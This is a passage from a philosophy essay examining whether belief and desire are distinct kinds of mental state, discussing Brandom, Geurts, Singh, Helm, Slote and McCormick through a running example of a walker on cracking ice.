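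A person is not always answerable for the content of her attitude. If she expects the ice to break and it holds, she was mistaken. If she fears that it will break and it holds, she may not have been mistaken, because her fear made her answerable only for there being a danger that it would break.

Debt works in a similar way. One man owes a hundred pounds because he borrowed it, another because he lost a bet, and a third because he drove into his neighbour's fence. The same thing need not have happened in the three men's minds, but "he owes a hundred pounds" is true of each for the same reason, which is that his creditor may now demand the money. On the answerability claim, "she believes that the ice is dangerous" similarly describes a definite standing but leaves open whether she came to have it by judging, by trusting or by being afraid.

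On this view, the word "belief" still does not cover everything. If the walker only imagines a giant pike under the ice, she is not answerable for anything. In Singh's example, a lawyer who accepts his client's innocence for the length of a trial has not made a mistake about the world if the client turns out to be guilty.

### Wanting as endorsing a pattern of inference

A scorekeeper who recorded only what people are answerable for would not yet have a way to record the walker's wish to stay alive. Brandom discusses desire in the fourth chapter of *Making It Explicit* and more briefly in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, where he calls his approach to practical reasoning non-Humean. In his example, a person reasons, "Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open my umbrella." Here "shall" expresses a commitment to act, which is close to what most philosophers call an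 intention.

A Humean will object that this reasoning has an unspoken premise, "I want to stay dry", because the fact about the umbrella is no reason to open it unless the person wants to stay dry. Brandom compares this with the inference "It is raining, so the streets will be wet." Someone could insist that this inference, too, needs another premise, "If it is raining, the streets will be wet." But a person who makes the inference already treats the rain as a reason to expect wet streets. The conditional makes explicit what she was doing, and she could do it before she had a word for "if". It also can't be a general rule that every inference needs its own principle as a premise, because the longer inference would then need another premise, and so on without end, as Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895.

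Brandom thinks that "I want to stay dry" has the same job in practical reasoning as the conditional has in the inference about rain. It makes explicit that the speaker endorses a whole pattern of inferences, in which *A* can be any action:

Only doing *A* will keep me dry, so I shall do *A*.

Someone who wants to stay dry is ready to treat many kinds of facts as reasons, such as facts about umbrellas, awnings and later trains. Likewise, to say that the walker wants not to drown is to say that she accepts inferences such as "Only stepping back will keep me from drowning, so I shall step back." The pattern allows for exceptions, so she can endorse it and still refuse to step back if doing so would drag her companion in.

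Smith holds that every motivating reason includes a desire. Brandom denies that all practical reasoning follows the pattern that "want" makes explicit, and gives two more examples. A bank employee reasons that he is going to work, so he shall wear a necktie. Someone else reasons that repeating a piece of gossip would harm a person to no purpose, so she shall not repeat it. A Humean would add a suitable desire to each inference, such as a desire to keep one's job or to avoid hurting people. On Brandom's account, the inference about the necktie is good for anyone who has that job, and the one about gossip is good for anyone at all, whatever they want. People make these patterns explicit with "ought". Smith can still call the second reasoner's stance a desire, but he again risks making his theory true by definition.

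This account of desire suits a person who reasons from what she wants, but it has more trouble with cravings. A man who is giving up smoking may feel a strong pull towards every cigarette he sees, yet reject any inference from "Only going to the shop will get me a cigarette" to "I shall go to the shop." The depressed man who still thinks his work worth doing may endorse the corresponding inference about his work and feel no pull towards it. Brandom could reply that both men are wrongly described. Perhaps the smoker, if he keeps ending up at the shop, endorses in practice what he rejects in words. But if he stays at home all evening longing for a cigarette, there is no such practice, and he still plainly wants one. "Want", like "belief", seems to have two senses here, and only one of them concerns what a person endorses.

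In this account, the cognitive-conative dichotomy becomes a distinction between commitments to how things are and commitments to act. Commitments of the first kind enter the practice through perception, when something in the world leads a trained observer to acknowledge one, as the crack leads the walker to acknowledge that the ice is breaking. Commitments of the second kind leave it through action, when acknowledging one leads a trained agent to change something in the world. Entitlement to the two kinds also passes between people differently. When the companion accepts the walker's measurement, he becomes entitled to it himself, but her entitlement to "I shall step back" does not pass to the diver in the dry suit, who has no wish to stay out of the water. Wants belong to neither group, because on this account wanting something is endorsing a pattern of inference, which is neither making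 a claim about the lake nor deciding to do anything in particular.

### Is a commitment social or psychological?

Other philosophers and linguists use the idea of commitment without the rest of Brandom's theory, and they disagree about where commitments are located. The linguist Bart Geurts places them between people. According to Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, Geurts treats a commitment as a three-place relation between two people and a proposition, in which *a* owes it to *b* to act as the truth of *p* would require. So *b* may act on *p* and hold *a* responsible for the consequences if *p* turns out to be false. For example, if the walker tells her companion that the ice will hold him and he falls through it, he may hold her responsible.

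Geurts insists that such commitments are social relations, not psychological states. The walker can be committed to *p* without suspecting it or ever having considered *p*. If she assures her companion that the ice is ten centimetres thick everywhere, she is committed to its being ten centimetres thick beside the reeds, even if she has not noticed the reeds.

He also divides commitments into "telic" ones, which specify a goal, and those that do not. A promise to fetch a rope is telic, and a claim that the rope is in the car is not. He also allows *a* and *b* to be the same person. A commitment to oneself is then an intention if it is telic and a belief if it is not. Harris adds the qualification that these commitments may be only the normative *aspects* of beliefs and intentions, which leaves room for other aspects, such as whatever makes a believer physically move.

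The place for *b* is useful when somebody lies. Suppose the walker privately thinks that the ice is unsafe but tells her companion that it will hold. She has committed herself to its holding, and he can blame her if it doesn't, but she does not believe that it will. If believing were simply being answerable to other people for what one has told them, liars would believe their lies. Geurts can record two commitments, one to the companion and an opposite one to herself. Brandom answers that people also acknowledge commitments by acting on them. The walker keeps off the ice herself, and anyone who sees this will enter on her score that she takes it to be unsafe. Both answers seem good, but both mean that a scorekeeper who wants to know what she believes has to look past her words to what she herself is prepared to rely on.

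Keshav Singh goes much further in that direction. He holds that believing that the ice is thin is a kind of commitment, but a psychological one. He begins with Pamela Hieronymi's observation, which Brandom could accept, that someone who believes *p* is answerable to questions and criticisms that bear on whether *p*. Singh agrees, but he thinks this answerability is a result of believing. Something must happen in the believer to make her answerable, and he wants to know what it is.

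Singh's answer is an act of will, in a broad sense. When Jacky commits herself to her partner Joan, she not only acquires a feeling but also puts herself under new standards for how to treat Joan, which she can fail to meet. Singh thinks people do the same thing whenever they form a belief. To believe *p* is to represent *p* as true and, in doing so, to place that representation under the standard that it is correct if and only if *p* is true. He calls this a monogamous relationship with the truth. The "only if" rules out any other test of correctness, such as whether the belief is useful.

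Singh uses this standard to separate belief from attitudes that resemble it. The lawyer who accepts that his client is innocent reasons and speaks as if that were true, just as a believer would, so one can't tell the two attitudes apart by what follows from them. But whether the lawyer's attitude is correct depends on what the trial requires, while whether the believer's is correct depends on whether the client is innocent. Whether it is correct to assume something for the sake of an argument depends on what the argument needs, and idle imagining seems to have no standard of correctness.

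The same standard explains why belief is tied to evidence. People have no direct access to most truths, so someone committed to the truth can pursue it only by following the evidence. She may slip into wishful thinking, much as one may let a partner down, but she can't knowingly base a belief on something she thinks has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Singh therefore denies that his view lets people believe whatever they like. He compares believing to sincere assertion, which is also voluntary, though nobody can sincerely assert what she takes to be false.

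If Singh is right, belief is a distinct kind of mental state after all, and answerability is an effect of belief rather than what belief consists in. His argument depends on the principle that someone is answerable for something only if a psychological event made her so. The chess bishop from the debate about norms suggests otherwise, since nothing has to happen inside the piece of wood to bring it under the rules. People do bind themselves by acts of will when they marry or make promises, but such an act is harder to find in the walker who hears a crack and immediately believes that the ice is breaking. Singh concedes that a person who comes to believe that it is 65 degrees Fahrenheit outside does not directly will all the ways in which she becomes answerable, but he thinks she wills the one standard from which the others follow. The only evidence for this act of will seems to be that she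 is answerable afterwards, and Brandom and Geurts explain her answerability without such an act.

### Animals and infants

The walker's dog stops at the edge of the lake and will not go further. Most people would say it believes the ice is dangerous. But the dog has made no claims, and nobody can ask it for its reasons. If belief is a standing in a practice of giving and asking for reasons, the dog seems to have no beliefs.

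Brandom largely accepts this. He separates responding reliably to something from understanding it. A parrot might learn to squawk "That's red" when and only when it sees red things, and so pick them out as accurately as any person. But it has no idea that whatever is red is coloured, or that whatever is red all over is not green, so it has not claimed that anything is red. The dog likewise tells thin ice from thick, but does not treat the thinness as a reason for or against anything. Brandom allows that it makes sense to talk about what dogs believe, though he holds that language users are then applying to the dog a way of describing behaviour that they originally use for one another, and that the dog's beliefs in this sense derive from theirs.

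Critics can reply that wolves kept off thin ice long before there was anyone to describe them. Brandom need not deny this. He can say that the wolf's reliable response to ice doesn't depend on people, and that only its description as a belief *that the ice is thin* depends on human practice. But this defence admits that something in the wolf takes in information about the ice and guides its steps. The walker surely has something similar, since she too might flinch at the crack before she claimed or inferred anything. So she has both her commitments and an inner state that does much of what functionalists say a belief does. Fodor would call the inner state her belief. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which of two real things should be called a belief.

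Infants are a slightly different case, because they are starting to join the practice. Adults talk to a baby who reaches under a blanket for a toy as if she had made a claim ("You think it's under there, do you?"), long before she can answer. Brandom can therefore say that she becomes answerable gradually, as people begin to hold her to commitments. But her belief about the toy doesn't seem to begin with their treatment of her, since she would have reached under the blanket even if they had left the room. Harris also cites nonverbal experiments suggesting that toddlers and even infants can keep track of what *other* people believe, although he doesn't consider the evidence conclusive.

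Singh's account faces the same objection, since a dog seems no more able to hold its representations to a standard of correctness than to make a claim. Of the three, Geurts can best answer the objection, if he relies on Harris's qualification. If commitments to oneself are only the normative aspect of belief, dogs may still have its other aspects.

### What makes the walker step back?

On Fodor's theory, when the walker steps back, a physical representation with the right role in her brain moves her legs. But a commitment is a status, like being in debt, and it is hard to see how a status could move anyone's legs.

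Harris presses this point against Geurts, who allows that a commitment can exist without anyone involved knowing about it. He imagines a speaker who has asserted *p* to a listener, but a shared delusion makes both think that she asserted the opposite. At the lake, the walker might have told her companion that the eastern side is the safe one, while both now remember her saying it was the western. On Geurts's definition, her commitment to the eastern side could still stand, but it would have no effect on what they do, and both would walk west. Harris concludes that people trying to communicate have good reason to care more about what their listeners believe, including what they believe about commitments, than about the commitments themselves.

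Brandom's reply depends on the difference between having a commitment and acknowledging it. He can agree that an unrecognised commitment moves nobody to act. The walker acts because she *acknowledges* a commitment to step back and has learned, as people generally do, to act on such acknowledgements. Brandom (2011), in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?*, adds that this behaviour counts as action because it always makes sense to ask what reasons there were for it.

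A critic will suspect that "acknowledging" is just a new name for believing and intending, which would bring the inner states back in. This is partly right, because the causes now belong to the agent and not to the score. But the answerability claim is compatible with people having something in their heads, as long as that something need not be of one kind. The walker can acknowledge that the ice is unsafe by saying so, by thinking it to herself or just by turning round, and the processes involved may be quite different each time. Similarly, "He paid because he owed the money" is a good explanation whether the debtor handed over cash or his bank paid automatically.

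The reply does not explain why such different processes should all fit the general pattern of wanting, believing and acting that Fodor describes. A common type of inner state would account for this. Brandom can appeal to training instead. Children and adults correct one another until what they do fits what they say, just as different makes of calculator give the same sums because their makers checked them against the same arithmetic. This is a fair answer for people who can talk, but it does not explain why the dog also goes where it has reason to think its food is, since nobody has trained the dog to match its actions to claims.

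A related worry is that keeping score seems to consist of having beliefs, since the companion has to believe that the walker asserted this or that. Brandom treats scorekeeping as a skill, which people can exercise without describing to themselves what they are doing, just as they can follow grammar without being able to state its rules. The companion's own beliefs are then further entries on the scores that he and other people keep for him. This avoids an outright circle, but it explains beliefs only by way of more scorekeeping, which will disappoint a reader who hoped to learn what believing is in other terms.

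### What kind of norm is a commitment?

Brandom's explanation of belief relies on norms. He hopes to replace representation as the basic notion in the theory of meaning, and *Brandom on the sources of normativity* identifies the notion of a social norm as its replacement. The same article calls the opening chapter of *Making It Explicit* one of the book's least satisfactory. In 2001, Gideon Rosen asked whether anyone understands norms better than meaning and, if so, whether the difference is large enough for norms to explain meaning.

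Laurier shows that commitment and entitlement can't correspond to the familiar notions of obligation and permission, as Brandom says they do. If someone is obliged to do something, she must also be permitted to do it. Yet people are often committed to things to which they are not entitled, as the walker was when she guessed. Permission does not match entitlement either. A person may be permitted to do something that she has no reason to do, whereas being entitled to something seems to require a reason for it.

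It is also not obvious that commitments give anyone reasons. Laurier imagines a man who is committed to killing his neighbour because he said he would. The man plainly has no reason to do it, at least in the sense in which people have reasons for what they are entitled to do. So Laurier doubts that the notion of commitment is normative at all.

A comparison with promising resolves part of this. Someone who promises the same field to two buyers is bound to both, though he had no right to make both promises and can't keep them both. This bond is a matter of norms, because each buyer may complain if he does not get the field, but it is not the same as an all-things-considered obligation. Geurts includes the same idea in his definition when he says what *b* may do if *p* proves false. On this reading, to be committed is to be open to certain demands from others. The man who threatened his neighbour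 is open to the demand that he withdraw the threat, though nobody may demand that he carry it out.

Laurier has another objection, which this comparison does not answer. For Brandom, the walker's first two claims lead to a third because nobody can be committed to them without also being committed to the ice's being unsafe. As it stands, this means only that having some commitments involves having another, much as being in Pittsburgh involves being in Pennsylvania. It doesn't mention reasons or describe anything the walker could do well or badly. But people draw inferences well or badly, and Brandom's whole account is supposed to be about giving reasons.

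Laurier looks for the missing norm in what people do when they infer. In his example, the fact that the sky is red is a reason for the speaker to *acknowledge* that it is not blue. He therefore proposes that inferential relations hold between entitlements and acknowledgements of commitments, rather than between commitments themselves. This fits the failed disavowal at the lake rather well. The walker is at fault for refusing to acknowledge her commitment to the ice being unsafe, although her own measurement and rule give her conclusive reason to. She can't be at fault for lacking that commitment, because she has it whatever she says.

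Brandom could accept the amendment without changing his account of scorekeeping. But most of the theory would then depend on acknowledging, which both moves the walker's legs and is what she does well or badly when she reasons. Laurier points out that Brandom's account of intentional states would leave these acts of acknowledgement unexplained. They are also the part of the account that comes closest to what everyone else calls believing. Brandom can still deny that acknowledging is a single kind of inner state, on the ground that people do it in speech, in silent thought and in action. Psychologists may be able to find out whether those performances have anything in common inside the head, but they cannot find this out by keeping score of commitments.

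## The view that emotions show the division to be false

A scorekeeper can record that the walker is afraid, and what her fear commits her to, without asking why she cares whether anyone drowns. Bennett Helm (2001) starts from that question in *Emotional Reason*. He thinks that philosophers have assumed a sharp distinction between cognition and conation, and so have misunderstood how people deliberate and get themselves to act. In his view, nobody can explain what it is to care about something while keeping that distinction.

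His account is easier to follow if the walker's six-year-old son is also at the lake. While she is talking, the boy goes out on the ice to fetch his old hat. Twenty metres from the bank he hears a crack and stands still, and she is terrified for him.

### The problem of import

Helm says that a thing has "import" for someone when it matters to them. The boy has import for the walker, but the hat does not. Her caring about him is awkward to classify as either a cognitive or a conative state.

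If caring is cognitive, the walker registers the value of her son's life much as she registers the thickness of the ice. That would explain how people can be right or wrong about what matters, but not why she runs for a rope. If Hume was right that learning how things are never moves anyone by itself, she would also need a desire to protect whatever is valuable, and the caring would then seem to lie in that desire.

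If caring is conative, she projects value onto the boy by wanting him to be safe. This explains why she runs, but not how anyone could be mistaken about what matters to them, since wanting a thing would be enough to make it matter. Yet a man may work for years towards a promotion and realise, once he has it, that it never meant much to him.

Tillmann Vierkant, in a review headed *Emotional Reason*, describes two older problems behind this one. The motivational problem is to explain how knowing that we ought to do something can move us to do it. The deliberative problem is that people think of their values both as things they choose and as things they discover. Helm claims that neither problem can be solved unless we give up the cognitive-conative divide.

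Helm finds the second difficulty in Jesse Prinz's recent theory as well. Prinz thinks that emotions are perceptions of changes in one's own body, and that representing something as valued is enough to make it valued. Helm objects that people can make judgements at will. If judging a thing valuable made it so, they could give themselves any reasons they liked, and such reasons would not constrain anyone.

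A Humean may ask why caring needs a separate explanation when his theory already includes desire. Helm replies with the example of a chess-playing computer. It has goals and chooses moves that will achieve them, so it is in states that the world must fit, which is enough for desire on Smith's account. But winning does not matter to the computer, whereas a dog that wants to go out cares about getting some fresh air. Helm concludes that wanting is more than being directed at a goal, and that direction of fit does not account for the difference between the dog and the computer.

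Helm also objects that if desires are only goal-states, we can criticise them only by comparing them with other desires. Someone might give up a third helping of chocolate cake because she would rather lose weight, but the theory gives her no way to judge whether losing weight is worth wanting. Some philosophers answer that a desire is rational if she would keep it were she fully informed and perfectly rational. Helm thinks this idealisation could only reveal further conflicts among her desires.

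Humeans about motivation can set this complaint aside, since their theory is only about what moves people. The chess computer example is harder for them to answer. They could say that the computer's goal-states lack most of what accompanies an animal's desires, such as pleasure, frustration and a tendency to notice whatever bears on the goal. Helm would agree but add that these are emotions, or close to them, so the Humean has had to use emotion to explain what a desire is.

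### Target, formal object and focus

Helm's own answer begins with the structure of a single emotion. The walker's fear has a *target*, the cracked ice, and a *formal object*, danger. It also has a *focus*, the thing she cares about and why the target counts as dangerous. Here the focus is her son. Cracked ice has to be dangerous to someone or something, so without a focus her evaluation of it would make no sense. In Helm's own example, a father is angry with his children for tracking mud indoors. The children are the target, offence is the formal object, and having a clean house is the focus.

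An emotion can therefore go wrong in two ways. One is that the target doesn't affect the focus as the emotion suggests. If the walker can see that the boy is standing on a gravel bank just under the surface, her fear is unwarranted. (If the gravel is there but she has no way of knowing it, her fear is still warranted, because Helm asks only that the target should intelligibly *seem* to threaten the focus.)

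The other way her fear can be unwarranted is that its focus does not matter to her. If she is also afraid for the hat, which she had meant to throw away that evening, that fear is unwarranted however thin the ice is. Her belief that the ice is thin can't go wrong in this way, because its truth doesn't depend on what she cares about. But to say that the hat does not matter to her, Helm needs an account of what it would be for it to matter.

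### What one fear commits her to

On Helm's view, being afraid for her son commits the walker to other emotions with the same focus, depending on what happens next. Lacewing, in *Emotion and Cognition*, gives a parent's concern for a child as an example of such a pattern. At the lake it might look like this, with the boy as the focus throughout:

| If this happens | She ought to feel | Target | What she feels it to be |
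|---|---|---|---|
| The ice cracks beside him | Fear | The ice | A danger worth avoiding |
| She learns that an older boy threw the hat out there to tempt him | Anger | The older boy | Someone who has wronged her and her son |
| He gets back to the bank | Relief | His escape | The end of the danger |
| A doctor finds him unhurt | Joy | The news | A good worth celebrating |
| He falls through and drowns | Grief | His death | A loss worth mourning |

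The pattern also includes desires. If she is afraid for him, she ought to want a rope, and next winter she ought to want a fence.

The "ought" here is one of consistency. Suppose she is terrified while the boy is on the ice but disappointed when he steps ashore. She may have her facts right, but being disappointed means treating his safety as bad, when in her terror she had treated it as good. Helm makes the same point about a father who is angry about the mud but upset when his children tidy up their toys without being asked.

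A single lapse doesn't destroy the pattern. If the walker is too exhausted to feel anything when her son reaches the bank, she falls short of what her fear committed her to, but she still cares about him. If she never felt anything, whatever happened to him, it would make no sense to say she cared. Similarly, a man who never notices dirt does not care about having a clean house. Helm calls these patterns "projectible", meaning that they carry over to new cases. Someone who knows how the walker has responded so far can tell how she will respond, and how she ought to, when the boy first rides a bicycle in traffic.

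Helm then argues from the pattern to import:

1. For the boy to have import is for him to be worthy of the walker's attention and action.
2. If she has the pattern, she notices what happens to him and is ready to act for his sake.
3. This is more than a habit, because her earlier emotions commit her to the later ones. She *ought* to notice and to act.
4. So the boy's import consists in nothing more than this: her emotions and desires form a rational pattern that centres on him and carries over to new cases.

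If this is right, the walker needs no further motive to act on what she cares about, because readiness to act is part of the pattern that caring consists in. She can also be mistaken, because any one emotion has to fit the rest of the pattern, and she can't produce a whole pattern at will as she might a judgement. The man with the promotion said that it mattered and worked hard for it, but perhaps he never worried when a rival seemed to be ahead and felt no joy when he got it. If so, most of the pattern was missing, and he was wrong about what mattered to him.

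Step 3 appeals to consistency with past emotions, which can't show that their focus deserves them. A man who has dreaded being seen in a cheap coat for thirty years, and has felt relief every time he got home unseen, has a pattern of emotions as orderly as the walker's. Helm accepts that the coat has import to the man, and treats whether it *ought* to as a further question. Import in this sense is therefore what matters to a particular person, which may not be really valuable.

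For Helm, the pattern also includes evaluative judgements in creatures with language, which lets him respond to the Humeans' example of the depressed man, who thinks his work worth doing but has lost all desire to do it. Helm allows that judgement can fail to move people, as in weakness of will and listlessness, but he sees these as breakdowns in something that normally works as a whole. If a judgement went without any matching emotion or desire for long enough, he thinks, there would be no clear fact about whether the thing mattered to the person. This is plausible for someone who has never cared about his work, but less so for a man who loved it until he fell ill, and who would say that the illness took away his desire without changing his opinion.

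### Why fear is not a belief plus a desire

A Humean can try to explain the pattern in the table using only beliefs and desires. The walker has one lasting desire, that her son be safe, and her beliefs change. When she believes that he is in danger, the desire gives rise to fear, and when she believes that he has escaped, it gives rise to relief. On this account, her emotions form a coherent pattern because they all arise from the same desire.

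Bonard offers a theory of this kind in *The Belief–Desire Appraisal Theory of Emotion*. He says that an emotion is typically an episode of coordinated changes in bodily responses, feelings, tendencies to act and "appraisals", which are rapid, low-level evaluations of how a situation bears on one's concerns. The appraisals operate on pairs of beliefs and desires, and drive the other changes. This improves on the older analysis, which treated fear as just the belief and the desire with a sensation added. It might also explain why the rescue worker is calm even though he has the same belief and desire as the walker, if years of training have changed how his appraisals work.

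Helm would deny that an account of fear can start from the lasting desire. Suppose the walker says she wants her son to be safe, but she is never afraid when he is in danger, relieved when he escapes, or angry with people who put him at risk. Helm thinks it would then be hard to see her as desiring his safety. She might have it as a goal, as the chess computer has winning. If being liable to such fear is part of having the desire, an account of fear that starts from the desire has already assumed fear. Helm therefore treats emotions and desires as two species of a single kind, which he calls felt evaluations.

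This argument works best for deep concerns. A man who wants to buy milk on his way home may walk an extra mile for it and feel nothing if the shop is shut. Helm claims only that such emotions normally go with desire, and he could say that the man would be annoyed if the shop were shut every day. Still, the man seems to want the milk this evening, and his wanting it explains his walk without reference to his emotions.

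Also, two things can be distinct even if they can be understood only together. Functionalists often define belief and desire together and still count two kinds of state. In chess, nobody could explain what a bishop is without mentioning the other pieces, yet bishops and rooks are different pieces. Even if nobody could have desires without emotions, the walker's fear might still consist of one part that represents the danger and another that moves her. Vierkant complains that Helm ignores realists such as Fodor and Dretske, and the omission matters here because Fodor could accept the whole table and say that the pattern exists because the walker has a sentence meaning "my son is safe" in her desire box.

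To close the gap, Helm needs a claim about the single fear. He says that she feels the ice as a danger *worth avoiding*, so that in feeling it she already sees the point of getting her son away from it. He supports this with actions that seem to need no separate desire. When someone jumps for joy, the jumping is itself the celebration, not a means of bringing one about. Helm also mentions people who tear at a photograph of someone they hate, a kind of case Rosalind Hursthouse made well known. A Humean who insists that these people must have wanted to act this way, just because they did, again risks making his theory true by definition.

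Another argument for the unity of fear uses an example that Lacewing reports from Peter Goldie, who took it from Michael Stocker. Someone believes that the ice is dangerous, then slips and begins to fear it. Goldie says that she now thinks of the ice in a new way, so the content of her thought has changed along with her feeling, and removing the feeling would not restore the old thought. Aaron Ben-Ze'ev disagrees because he holds that feelings have no content of their own and only express the person's state.

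The example does not decide between them, because a person who slips also learns how little grip she has and how hard the ice is. A defender of components can say that she now has a more detailed belief with a feeling added to it. A better test would be a case in which fear comes without new information. A parent who has watched a child skate happily for an hour may suddenly become afraid, though nothing on the ice has changed. Goldie would say that the ice now looks different to her, and Ben-Ze'ev that it looks the same but she feels worse. Introspection may not be precise enough to show which is right.

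### Does the caring or the fear come first?

Helm says that the walker's fear is warranted only if her son matters to her, and that her son matters to her because she has a pattern of such fears and other emotions. Helm himself raises the objection that this looks circular. He replies that import and the emotions emerge together, with neither coming first, and that neither makes sense without the other. He regards this kind of circularity as normal and harmless.

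Not every such package is harmless, since two liars can vouch for each other. But Helm's reply is sound if one distinguishes a single emotion from the pattern it belongs to. Similarly, in a legal system whose law consists entirely of past rulings, any one ruling can be mistaken because it can conflict with all the others. The walker's fear for the hat is mistaken in this sense, because nothing else she feels, wants or judges supports it. On Lacewing's reading of Helm, a phobia is also mistaken because it conflicts with how the person otherwise evaluates what she fears.

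The comparison also shows a limit of coherence. If the courts repeat a bad ruling often enough, it becomes the law. Similarly, if the walker dreaded losing the hat, rejoiced when she got it back and was furious with anyone who touched it, the hat would matter to her. That may be acceptable, because people do care about hats. But if she felt all this for the hat and nothing for her son, most people would call her wrong, not just unusual, even though her emotions would be fully coherent.

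Helm can appeal to conflicts between emotion and judgement, which he thinks a person ought to resolve by revising one or the other. He borrows an example from Julia Annas about a woman called Mary, who is courteous to her colleagues but humiliates waiters and screams at her son's football coach. In one version, a colleague convinces Mary that everyone deserves respect, but her feelings about waiters do not change. Helm says that she ought to change them. In another version, Mary starts out respecting everybody, and egoistic arguments persuade her that only courtesy to her social equals matters. Her feelings again do not change, but Helm thinks it more plausible in this case that they are right and her new judgement is wrong.

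Both verdicts are easy to accept, but the two cases have the same structure. In each, a new judgement conflicts with an old pattern of feeling, and Mary could restore coherence by changing either one. Vierkant objects that in Helm's examples the correction always favours the intuitively plausible result, and that Helm's own concepts don't explain why. He says that coherence is ultimately Helm's only test of a felt evaluation, although Helm criticises other philosophers for relying on coherence. Lacewing has a related worry that Helm lets import be relative to an individual, whereas robust objectivity would have to be independent of any particular person. Lacewing adds that people learn what merits fear or anger from the society they grow up in, and thinks Helm misses this social side of import.

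These objections weaken Helm's solution to the deliberative problem more than they weaken his case against the dichotomy. Helm hopes people can discover what is worth caring about, but for that they need some standard besides the coherence of their own responses. To reject the dichotomy, he needs only the more modest claim that the walker can be mistaken about what matters *to her*, through states that also move her to act. The pattern allows for that kind of mistake.

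### Slote's view that believing is favouring

Helm leaves plain factual beliefs as they were. Michael Slote and Miriam Schleifer McCormick go further, and hold that beliefs are themselves emotional.

Slote, whose view is the earlier of the two, holds that to believe something is to be in the emotional state of favouring a particular way of seeing the world. The reviewer of his book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that this may be what people mean when they say that a claim "feels right". One of Slote's arguments is that, because a belief and a desire together lead someone to act, the belief must contain some motivation of its own, a readiness to put it to practical use. The reviewer answers with an example from baking. Sugar makes dough rise faster by feeding the yeast, but no part of the sugar is directed towards rising. Beliefs may likewise help desires to produce action without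 being motivating themselves.

Slote also argues from open-mindedness. He says that considering someone's opinion with an open mind requires feeling a little of the favour she feels towards it. Anyone who examined her opinion without this feeling would resemble a psychopath looking for weak points. If open-mindedness requires this sort of empathy, the other person's belief must contain an emotion to empathise with. But the reviewer, who teaches philosophy, describes considering students' views respectfully, and allowing that they may be right, without being at all drawn to them. That seems open-minded enough, so this argument also fails to show that belief is emotional.

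### McCormick's view that belief is an emotion

McCormick relies on a comparison with fear. Someone who is afraid feels that there is danger, and McCormick (2025), in *Belief as emotion*, claims that someone who believes something feels that the way she represents the world is accurate. Her main argument has four premises:

1. Emotions blend representation with feeling, and the ingredients are not separate mental states that have merely come together.
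2. Belief is a blend of this sort. The walker represents the ice as thin and feels that this is accurate.
3. The feeling of accuracy is a kind of evaluation, as the feeling of danger is.
4. Emotions are a very varied group, which already includes curiosity and contentment as well as fear and anger.

She concludes that belief belongs in the group too.

The argument against the dichotomy depends mostly on premise 1, because if the representing and the feeling were separable, belief would be a compound, which the dichotomy allows. In *Belief is an emotion*, a short essay for general readers, McCormick says that most theorists of emotion accept such blends. Helm accepts something close to this, but Bonard's theory shows that a defender of belief and desire still has an alternative.

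McCormick supports premise 2 partly by appealing to beliefs that don't fit the orthodox view. On that view, which Flores states in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, a person believes something only if she has the capacity to respond to evidence by rationally updating her belief. McCormick thinks this tradition takes a flawless information-processing system as its ideal believer. Its defenders then have to treat human moods and feelings as contamination, or deny that stubborn states such as delusions, implicit biases and some religious convictions are beliefs at all. If beliefs are emotions, it is unsurprising that they sometimes persist against the evidence and have uneven effects on what people do, because the same is true of fears.

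In comments also titled *Belief as emotion* (*Asian Journal of Philosophy*, 2025), Matthew McGrath questions whether the standard view has the limitations she finds in its treatment of delusions, implicit bias, political opinions and trust. He also questions whether it is plausible that belief is an emotion.

The first doubt seems justified for at least some of these states. The constraint that Flores defends requires only a capacity, which people can have without using. A man who refuses to read anything critical of his party may still be able to weigh such criticism. If he is, his political opinion is a belief on the orthodox view as well. McCormick would need cases of people who lack the capacity but still clearly believe.

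Déjà vu supports the second doubt. A visitor to an unfamiliar town may feel strongly that she has stood in its square before, while knowing that she has never been there. She represents herself as having been there, and the representation feels accurate, but she does not believe it. McCormick could reply that the visitor's other feelings about where she has been outweigh this one. But then a state is a belief because it prevails over its competitors and guides what the person says and does, and functionalists can describe that without mentioning feelings.

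Many beliefs also seem to involve no feeling. The walker has believed all day that it is winter, mostly without thinking about it. McCormick has a better reply here, because emotions can also last for years without being felt. A man may be angry with his brother even while asleep, in that he is ready to feel angry whenever his brother comes to mind. Perhaps the walker's belief is a similar readiness to feel that "it is winter" is accurate. But she is equally ready to put on a coat and to expect an early sunset, and it is not clear why the readiness to feel is what makes this a belief.

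Some evidence about how people keep track of each other's minds also counts indirectly against McCormick. *I Hear You Feel Confident* (Bricker 2022) compares belief with credence, which is a degree of belief, such as being 80 per cent sure. Bricker argues that our mindreading systems, the mental mechanisms we use to follow what others think, track credence like an emotion, as a representation combined with a feeling, but track belief as a representation alone. If he is right, McCormick's description fits confidence better than belief, and feeling that one's representation is accurate does sound much like feeling confident. But as with the studies Harold relied on, how people detect or classify a state may be a poor guide to what the state is.

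### An account of value and an account of belief

Helm and McCormick reject the dichotomy for different reasons, and neither relies on the other's theory. Helm argues from an account of value. He thinks nothing could matter to anyone without states that both respond to what matters and move people to act on it. His conclusion applies to emotions, desires and evaluative judgements. McCormick argues from an account of belief, and her conclusion applies even to the belief that the ice is four centimetres thick.

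The two accounts are also hard to combine. For Helm, every emotion has a focus that the person cares about, and nobody can have one type of emotion without being capable of many others. Suppose the walker notices in passing that nine reeds are growing beside the jetty. If her belief about the reeds is an emotion in Helm's sense, it must concern something she cares about, and she ought to be disappointed if she has miscounted. The most obvious focus is getting things right, but she may not care at all whether she is right about the reeds. McCormick can say that emotions don't need a focus, but then she is using a wider notion of emotion than Helm's. She can't use his argument that emotions are indivisible, because it depends on the pattern of responses around a focus.

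McCormick's thesis would also leave belief distinct from other emotions. Fear and anger are both emotions, but they are different states with different formal objects. If she is right, belief differs from both because its formal object is accuracy. A theory of belief would then have to explain what the feeling of accuracy is and how it differs from the visitor's feeling in the square.

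## The view that desires are beliefs, or that one state can be both

McCormick concludes that belief is an emotion. Other critics of the standard view start from desire and argue that it is closer to belief than that view allows. Some say that a single state can both represent how things are and move a person to act. Others say that to desire something is to believe something about it, for example that it is good. The two proposals face different objections, because a state might both represent and motivate without being a belief about what is good.

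### Besires

J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" for a single state that is both a belief and a desire. The usual example is John McDowell's virtuous person, who sees what a situation requires and needs nothing else to move him to act. Suppose two strangers are on the bank when a boy out on the ice hears it crack. Both know how thick the ice is and how far out he has gone. The kind stranger sees that the boy needs help and looks for a rope, while the callous one does nothing. A Humean would say that the two men have the same beliefs but only the kind one wants to help. McDowell would say that the callous man does not fully see what the kind man sees.

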